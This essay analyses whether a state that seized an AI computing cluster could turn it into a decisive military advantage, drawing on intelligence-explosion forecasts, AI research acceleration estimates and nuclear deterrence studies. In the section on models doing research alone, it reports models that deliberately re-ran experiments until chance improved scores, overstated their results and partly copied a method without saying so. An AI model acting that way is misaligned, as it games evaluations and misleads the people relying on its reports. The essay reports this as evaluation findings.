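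Running many copies of a model would make up for much of its poor work. If each copy did a third less than it could, a host with 50,000 copies would still get as much done as more than 30,000 copies working at full capacity. But extra copies help less with an operation that the host can attempt only once, because a hidden error could ruin it and all the copies might share the same fault. Unreliability therefore reduces the chance of a decisive result more than it reduces the model's everyday usefulness.

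### Useful at once and decisive at once

Within a week or two, a host with readable weights and a capable staff could use the models to repair software, translate intercepted messages, and probe its own and other people's networks for weaknesses. This would be useful to any army, but it would fall far short of a decisive advantage over rivals that have good models of their own and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

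A high success rate against individual systems can still leave little chance of disabling a rival's forces. Suppose that doing so meant breaking into fifty separate systems at about the same time, with a 90% chance of success on each. If the chances were independent, all fifty attacks would succeed only about once in 200 attempts. Forty-five successes would be very valuable for espionage, but a state that had to disable all fifty systems would have failed. If one flaw opened all fifty, however, the overall chance would rise to nearly 90%. A practical weakness in widely used cryptography would therefore be much more dangerous than a high test score against any single network.

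AISI's scores can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's real success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%, but all twelve attempts were on the same network, and the model might have failed every time on a different one. The tests also let the model start at any time, use a target that doesn't change and end at a fixed goal. In a war, the defenders disconnect machines, repair what they find and use AI themselves, and breaking into a network matters only if it changes what ships, aircraft and troops can do. The tests include no military forces, so nobody can infer that effect from them.

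Tests on chosen tasks may also understate a model's military value. Researchers choose problems with clear answers so that they can score them, and they leave out anything illegal or too dangerous to try. If a model were most useful for deceiving an enemy's commanders or coordinating a large campaign, the published results would barely reflect it.

The consultants' lower threshold of 1946, an important influence on the outcome of a war, is harder to judge. Attacks on poorly protected power, transport and communications could perhaps reach it within days or weeks of a seizure if fighting had already begun and the seizer had already chosen its targets. Gains in planning, logistics and weapons software would probably take months, because armies have to test new tools and learn to trust them. This range is much wider than for a nuclear plant with finished material in store. The difference comes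 mainly from the time needed to use the model, since the host can get it running in about a week in the favourable case.

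## Forecasts of AI research carried out by a seized cluster

A host that seized a cluster and its trained models would start level with the company that made them. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to pull ahead of that company and of every state with comparable models, probably without getting more chips. The most discussed way to do this is to use the models for AI research. If they found better ways to train and run AI systems, the same chips would support more capable models, which could find the next improvements faster.

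AISI's *Technical primer* describes AI doing AI research as a potential feedback loop, in which progress could speed up or slow down. If the loop works through software alone and progress keeps accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also consider explosions in which AI improves chip technology or expands the whole industry that makes chips. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and the other two types to spread it across many countries. In the first months, whoever seized a cluster could attempt only a software explosion, because a cluster doesn't include a chip factory.

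### The condition for acceleration

Research usually gets harder as it goes on, because people find the easy ideas first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, ask whether AI systems could improve fast enough to overcome this effect. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software quality has doubled if the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same standard, for instance by running twice as many copies of a model.

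Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the doublings come at regular intervals. If *r* is greater than 1, the work required grows more slowly than the researchers' speed, so the intervals shrink and progress accelerates. If *r* is less than 1, the intervals lengthen and progress slows.

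In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The first doubling takes 60 days in every case in the table.

| *r* | First five doublings, in days | Days to 32 times the starting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60, 42, 30, 21, 15 | 169 |
| 1.2 | 60, 53, 48, 42, 38 | 241 |
| 1 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 60, 81, 109, 146, 197 | 593 |
| 0.5 | 60, 120, 240, 480, 960 | 1,860 |

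A modest error in *r* changes the forecast substantially. If *r* is 1.2, the seizer reaches 32 times the starting quality in eight months, but if it is 0.7, that takes more than a year and a half. Eth and Davidson conclude from past research on AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But people did that research while computing power was growing quickly, so it is indirect evidence of what AI systems would achieve on a fixed set of chips.

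### The main forecasts

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates AI progress from the point where AI can replace all human AI researchers. It assumes that software progress initially speeds up by 2 to 32 times, that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, and that there is a ceiling on how far software can improve. It gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress is what AI gained in a typical recent year from better software and more chips combined.

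On these figures, a 14-day head start would be worth about six weeks of progress at the old pace if AI research made three years of progress in one year, and about 20 weeks if it made ten. Both estimates are averages over the whole year.

The percentages come from informed guesses put through a formula. The range for *r* runs from well below the value needed for acceleration to far above it, so the simulation can't show whether *r* is high enough. In a later online discussion, the author agreed that the range for the ceiling should have been much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions.

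The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict when such a process could start. Its most relevant milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. As late as August 2026, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

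The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario from 2025. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

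*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers by estimating how quickly the speed-up minus 1 doubles. If engineers work three times as fast and the excess of 2 doubles every six months, they would work nine times as fast a year later. Other methods give later dates. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, listed on *Notes*, METR's page of informal research updates, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

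For a seizer, the time from automated research to AI far beyond human level matters more than when that period begins. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the same progress would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is much longer than the two weeks or two months another state might take to respond to a seizure, but not obviously longer than the year that the 1946 consultants gave.

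All of these forecasts are about a leading company that keeps its staff and continues to get new chips, but a seized cluster would have neither advantage.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research requires experiments, which use the same chips that run the AI researchers. Having a thousand times as many ideas would be of little use without enough chips to test them.

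A common way to model this is

research effort = labour^*a* × computing^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the importance of labour, between 0 and 1. If labour and computing matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and doubling the labour on fixed chips raises research effort by only about 41%. For progress to accelerate, *r* × *a* must then be greater than 1, which means that *r* must be greater than 2. With *r* at 1.2, successive doublings would take 60, 76, 95, 120 and 151 days. The same *r* that gave acceleration in the earlier table now gives a process that fades.

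Eth and Davidson also consider the months it takes to train a model from scratch, but find possible ways around both this delay and the limited compute for experiments. Developers can improve an existing model instead of retraining it. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments and abandon hopeless ones sooner. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed for a useful experiment halves each time software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many, and the condition is again *r* > 1.

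How much these workarounds help depends on the size of the experiments. Under the earlier assumptions about training times, the UAE cluster of December 2026 could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about five days. A test at 1% of that size would take about 70 minutes on the whole cluster, so the seizer could run about 20 a day, or fewer after setting aside the capacity the AI researchers themselves need. That is plenty if small tests reliably predict what will work in a full run, but otherwise the seizer has to wait days for each answer.

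Some methods pay off only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. If past progress came largely from methods like this, a seizer with a fixed number of chips couldn't expect progress to continue at the same rate. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months, before the scale of training has changed much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

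The METR report also changed Davidson's view of bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a matching acceleration in computing, which rules out the strongest view of bottlenecks, that progress can go no faster than its scarcest input. A shortage of chips could still slow progress later, which he had always found more plausible. The report made him much more confident that AI research will be automated early, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

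The objection is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, but it still applies with some force to a seizer. Unlike a company, a seizer under embargo could not buy or rent more chips if it ran short.

### Fewer chips and missing staff

A seizer would hold only part of the world's computing capacity. Once AI systems do all the research, a cluster's chips determine how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. In the simple model, a cluster with a quarter of the chips therefore takes four times as long to complete each doubling.

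Colossus 2 has about 4.4 times the capacity of the UAE cluster of December 2026. If a doubling took 60 days on Colossus 2, it would take 267 days at the UAE site, and a head start of two weeks or even two months would hardly matter. The real gap might be smaller, since many copies of a model duplicate each other's work and the larger cluster would waste more capacity, but the waste would have to be enormous to cancel a fourfold difference.

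The loss of foreign staff matters most before AI research is fully automated. Suppose, using invented staff numbers, that the company has 1,000 good researchers and uses Colossus 2, while the seizer has 50 and uses the UAE site, and that AI speeds up all of them equally. If labour and computing are equally important, the seizer's research would go at about 11% of the company's speed. If AI could do all the research, this would rise to about 22%, because only the difference in chips would remain. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, automation would therefore remove the disadvantage of having fewer researchers. A cluster that would be nearly useless for research to an inexperienced government in 2026 might be much more useful a year or two later.

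Even then, the company would stay ahead as long as it used its own chips for the same purpose, but it might choose not to. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a shared measure of progress to support common safety standards. As Kaplan explains the proposal, each company would commit not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A seizer that ignored such limits could overtake larger rivals that observed them. The rivals could respond by dropping the limits, and how quickly they did so would then matter as much as the number of chips.

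### Research by models working alone

Two sets of tests in 2026 are especially relevant to a seizer without experienced staff, because AI systems were given a research problem and worked on it alone.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the published method, each got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and 35% on a generous reading. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

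Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that this was deliberate. Their write-ups overstated the quality and originality of their results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it in training. Astra did best, with an unacknowledged partial copy of the method.

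The main problem here was unreliable research, not a shortage of chips. If its GPUs were H100s, the UAE cluster could supply the 3,000 GPU-hours for one such project in 43 seconds, which is enough for 2,000 projects a day. With the models of mid-2026, however, those projects would produce misleading reports, and a seizer would have few people able to check them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the same work, argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers, so good scores on them can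 be misleading.

Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and models have improved quickly since. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier would have. Still, in mid-2026 the models could do the engineering but couldn't reliably produce a new idea that worked, so whoever seized a cluster would have had to provide the judgement.

### Research by companies with AI help

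The best evidence of what companies achieve by combining their models with experienced researchers comes from Anthropic. METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate on Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

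METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check either judgement.

If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing for training. Growth in computing has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate, or 2 to 3 times as fast once she allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour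 and experiments matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the necessary increase today is around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

Those self-reports are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a more objective measure. It reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

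Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. However, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. So Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-time gain, made later. In that case, AI assistance would explain much less of it, and the seizer could expect no special benefit from the feedback loop.

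METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. That is possible, but METR's reasons are redacted. AI probably does speed up research at Anthropic considerably. However, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast depends heavily on the 80% figure, which is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

Google DeepMind's account of how much AI speeds up its research changed within weeks. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. FutureSearch notes that, according to the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research had not been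 reached. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Research may have sped up during those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely to mean any help from AI. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

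### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses for 13 models since 2022, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

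AI research may not have caused this change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Such a backlog would produce a steep but temporary fall. METR's fit has less than a year of data after the break, which isn't enough to tell a backlog from a lasting change.

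The loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability do not show the same break. METR's researchers suggest this could be because models differ in how well they use longer answers. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore poor evidence of a sevenfold change in the speed of AI progress. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that Pachocki nevertheless expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

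### The most likely growth path and its timing

The evidence from 2026 fits steady growth less well than it fits exponential growth that has recently sped up. It doesn't yet show the accelerating path, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's estimate compares one year's average with an earlier average, and the loss data show one change of slope. A single increase in the growth rate could be the start of continued acceleration or a shift to a faster constant rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so a second increase might be hard to recognise in time.

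Sytsma estimates that software progress matched a doubling of computing power every six months. Cotra's speed-up of two to three times would shorten that doubling time to two to three months. The 60-day example is therefore plausible for a leading company with its staff and chips, though at the fast end of the range. With a 60-day doubling time, a 14-day head start would put one of two equal clusters ahead by a factor of about 1.2. At the UAE site, with AI doing all the research and the doubling time constant, a 32-fold improvement would take about 3.7 years. Even with *r* at 2, it would take about two years. On a cluster as large as Colossus 2, the same improvement would take about six to ten months under these assumptions, or much longer if progress slowed.

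Nobody knows how many doublings separate current models from a decisive advantage, or whether better software could provide one against a nuclear-armed rival. Any conversion time in weeks or months therefore depends on guesses about the first doubling time, the value of *r*, the effect of limited chips and the number of doublings required. If four independent factors in a forecast are each uncertain by a factor of two, the result is uncertain by a factor of about four, so a forecast of three months would mean anything from about three weeks to a year.

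## Whether superior AI would defeat a nuclear-armed rival

Even if the seizer's research gave it much better AI than any other state, it would still have to turn that lead into power over its rivals, some of which could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Most of the proposed ways to do this require factories, satellites, weapons and trained forces, none of which come with a computing cluster, so they would probably take years. An attack that used only software and existing weapons could be much faster, but there is little evidence that one would work.

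### The case that a short lead could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that superior AI would defeat a nuclear-armed rival in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. It lost more than 3,000 tanks, compared with the coalition's 31.

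Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as that. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. He also thought the side in the lead could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

His figures are less alarming if the head start is short. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per calendar year, so a two-week head start would be worth about five months of progress at the old pace, and a two-month head start about 20 months. The seizer would need a lead of two or three years to match the technological gap in the Gulf War, and Iraq, unlike the rival considered here, had no nuclear weapons. A lead of months would be enough only if progress were much faster, or if one capability,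 such as the hacking he describes, were decisive by itself.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a later and more detailed case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford the satellites and interceptors needed to disarm a nuclear rival. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he estimates that this would take two to five years from when a state gained a sufficient lead in AI.

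Pimpale, who defends the idea that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, gives a conversion time of at least two years, compared with the consultants' one. Pimpale also thinks that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it. A Gulf state that seized a cluster would have no comparable missiles, submarines or space industry, however good its models were.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes three conditions the first state with superintelligence would have to meet to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military capability would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would have to undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. And it would have to do both before anyone stopped it, since a state that saw such an advantage coming would have good reason to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman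 take these conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and argue that if the conditions held, the race could easily start a war. They don't argue that the conditions will hold.

Whoever seized an AI computing cluster would find it especially hard to gain a decisive advantage before anyone intervened, because the seizure would be public and every government would know where the chips were.

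### From computing to military force

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways a state could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the rival's nuclear forces, disable the networks that command them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Aschenbrenner adds two broader routes, new weapons and rapid economic growth.

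| Route | Work a cluster could do | Work that needs hardware or people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling cyberattack | Find flaws and write attack code | Get into isolated networks; follow up with military force | Unknown |
| Destroying nuclear forces | Search and combine sensor data | Build satellites, underwater drones and accurate weapons; train crews | 2–5 years after a sufficient AI lead, with missile defence (Pimpale) |
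| Missile defence | Predict flight paths; design interceptors | Build, test and launch thousands of interceptors | Included in the 2–5 years |
| New weapons | Design and simulate them | Build prototypes, test them, set up production, train forces | A century of progress in under a decade (Aschenbrenner) |
| Economic growth | Do office work and research | Build robots, factories and power plants | At most a decade (Aschenbrenner) |

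A cyberattack is the option closest to pure computation, but it also has difficult physical steps. The American nuclear command network alone has more than 150 systems. States disconnect the most sensitive parts of such networks from all others, so an attacker may need a person or a device on the inside. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the target might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a nuclear attack. Current models' measured success on a simulated company network is weak evidence of how AI would perform against such a target.

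The disruption from even a successful cyberattack would probably be temporary. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target restored its communications. Cutting off the government also might not stop retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

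AI could help most with finding weapons where a state already has the data. Winter-Levy considers the search for truck-mounted missile launchers a natural task for AI, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can study. Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Pimpale suggests using a large fleet of radar and laser satellites to search for them, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites detect. The first satellite of a planned American radar fleet is due to launch in 2028. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

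Missile defence depends most heavily on factories. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping all of them, assuming independent shots and no decoys. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and mass-producing and launching them would continue long after the design was finished.

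Aschenbrenner pointed to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders reportedly intercepted. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. Defending a large country against intercontinental missiles is also much harder than defending a small one against shorter-range weapons. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system, costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

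The cluster can speed up the design of new weapons but may do little for the later steps. Fearon argues that if an AI system designed an excellent drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production and use. Economic growth is even slower, since an economy growing at 30% a year would take about three years to double in size relative to one growing at 3%. Even a huge economic lead may not be enough, because the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons.

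### Retaliation with the weapons that survive

A disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons (an illustrative number), and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch. On average, three will survive, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If missile defence then stops 90% of the survivors, each of the original weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the attacker still faces a 26% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory.

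This calculation treats each weapon separately, but a real attack could easily fail on many weapons for the same reason. If a new kind of decoy fooled the attacker's sensors, dozens of missiles might survive. A state couldn't measure that risk beforehand, because it can't test an attack on all of its rival's submarines, launchers and silos at once. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

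Strategists disagree about how much a nearly perfect attack would be worth. Most academic specialists think that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other 90% would gain the attacker little. American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, AI could give the leading country an advantage well before it made retaliation impossible, because that country's threats to escalate would become more credible. The disagreement is about what political leaders would be willing to risk, so engineering can't settle it.

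Fearon describes a crisis between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, whereas in a conventional war, he says, the stronger side can win even if it cares less. If superior AI let one state limit the damage from a nuclear attack, that state could accept more risk. But a government fighting for its survival would probably still accept more risk than one seeking domination.

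The rival can also change its forces while the leader prepares. It can build decoys, cover roads with netting, move its launchers more often and isolate its command networks more strictly. Much of this needs no advanced AI. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop, apparently in part in response to American missile defence.

Pimpale replies that the leader would adapt faster and more cheaply. He suggests that a missile might now cost $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

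He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. The companies put 28–48% of their spending into research and development and 21–22% into administration and sales, and AI might take over much of both. Most of the remaining 31–51% goes to making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work at no cost, total costs would fall by about 50–70%. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to make and launch their rockets for roughly 70–80% less.

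Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The example is convincing for electronics made in small numbers, but less so for welding, assembly and launches. A tenfold fall in cost is possible, but these companies' accounts better support a smaller one. The hundredfold fall in his interceptor example would require much more than automating office work.

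Winter-Levy's point about speed is harder to dismiss. He compares how quickly the leader turns AI progress into military advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, a dangerous period follows, even if it is temporary. The Cold War shows that a rival can leave a weakness unfixed for years. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them, and the US Navy became quite good at tracking them, though it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

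The rival may also fail to notice that such a period has begun. It would see thousands of new interceptors but might not see that an AI system had become much better at analysing old satellite images. Lalwani accepts that a very fast improvement in AI could change the conclusion about deterrence.

Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, emphasises that governments act on what they believe about an opponent's AI. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might put its missiles on higher alert or attack first. A seizer could therefore provoke a nuclear crisis long before it gained a decisive advantage, or even if it could never gain one.

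### Close rivals and slow armies

After a seizure, the opponent is more likely to be a state with access to an equally good or slightly older AI model than an army with nothing similar, which is the opponent in most descriptions of AI-enabled victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state whose AI is at level 30 on some scale might defeat one at level 15 but be unable to defeat one at level 29.

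Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention reasons why a small lead may stay small. They cite Brundage and Werner, who expect additional computing power and data to yield diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than moving ahead. A rival can also steal the leader's weights or train its own model on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a software intelligence explosion might still put a leader far ahead, and they regard the question as open.

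Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that better decisions would win wars as easily as people imagine. He uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example. The plan was brilliant but a gamble, because the French and British might have recognised it in time and cut off the attacking army. An AI system might find the best gamble available and still lose. An opponent can also be deliberately unpredictable. Fearon notes that if a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't work out which one he will choose.

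AI systems would also act faster than people, but Weisiger expects opponents to adapt to that too. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Equipment that gives one side an advantage becomes an obvious target, so an army that relies on it has to replace it constantly. How quickly the army can manufacture replacements then limits how much it gains from faster software.

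Armed forces usually take years to absorb a major new technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, thought it rather unlikely that any state could quickly turn AI into military dominance. Armies have to test equipment, retrain people and rewrite their plans. Winter-Levy expects these delays to remain even if the technology improves overnight, though he calls their length "unknowable". History makes a delay of years plausible, but nobody has measured the delay for the kind of AI a seizer would hope to develop.

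The time armies need to absorb new technology helps the other states only if it delays the seizer more than it delays their own countermeasures. A seizer that had planned for years might have trained its forces on weaker models and be ready to switch to better ones, while its surprised rivals would start later. But nets, decoys and disconnected networks are easier to introduce than a new way of fighting, so the defender often has the simpler task.

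These factors protect nuclear powers and advanced armies best. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects the first states to use AI well could win territory from opponents without nuclear weapons. Whoever seized AI clusters could therefore reach the consultants' threshold against a weaker neighbour but still be unable to threaten the survival of a nuclear power.

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

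The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, partly because the country had very few bombs it could use for much of the four years the monopoly lasted. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) recounts that the United States had only a few bombs after the war, and that the scientists who assembled them were going back to civilian jobs. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none assembled. According to Jacob Battle, Strategic Air Command, the force meant to deliver the bombs, had half its intended manpower and only 22 aircraft able to carry atomic weapons. It also had no access to the bombs.

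By January 1949, the command had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six bomb-assembly teams, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Building a force that could attempt a large atomic campaign had taken more than three years from the first explosions.

A committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon then studied what such a campaign would achieve. Its May 1949 report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. Assuming every bomb reached its target, the committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%.

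The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought most Soviet people would become more willing to fight, and that Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It expected shortages, especially of fuel, to weaken them later. Even so, the committee considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and thought using it early would bring enormous advantages.

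By 1949, the American arsenal had reached the consultants' threshold but did not give the United States a decisive advantage. Winter-Levy treats the monopoly as a case in which American leaders held back for political and moral reasons. Those reasons mattered, but the committee's findings suggest that the leaders also had less power than the word "monopoly" implies.

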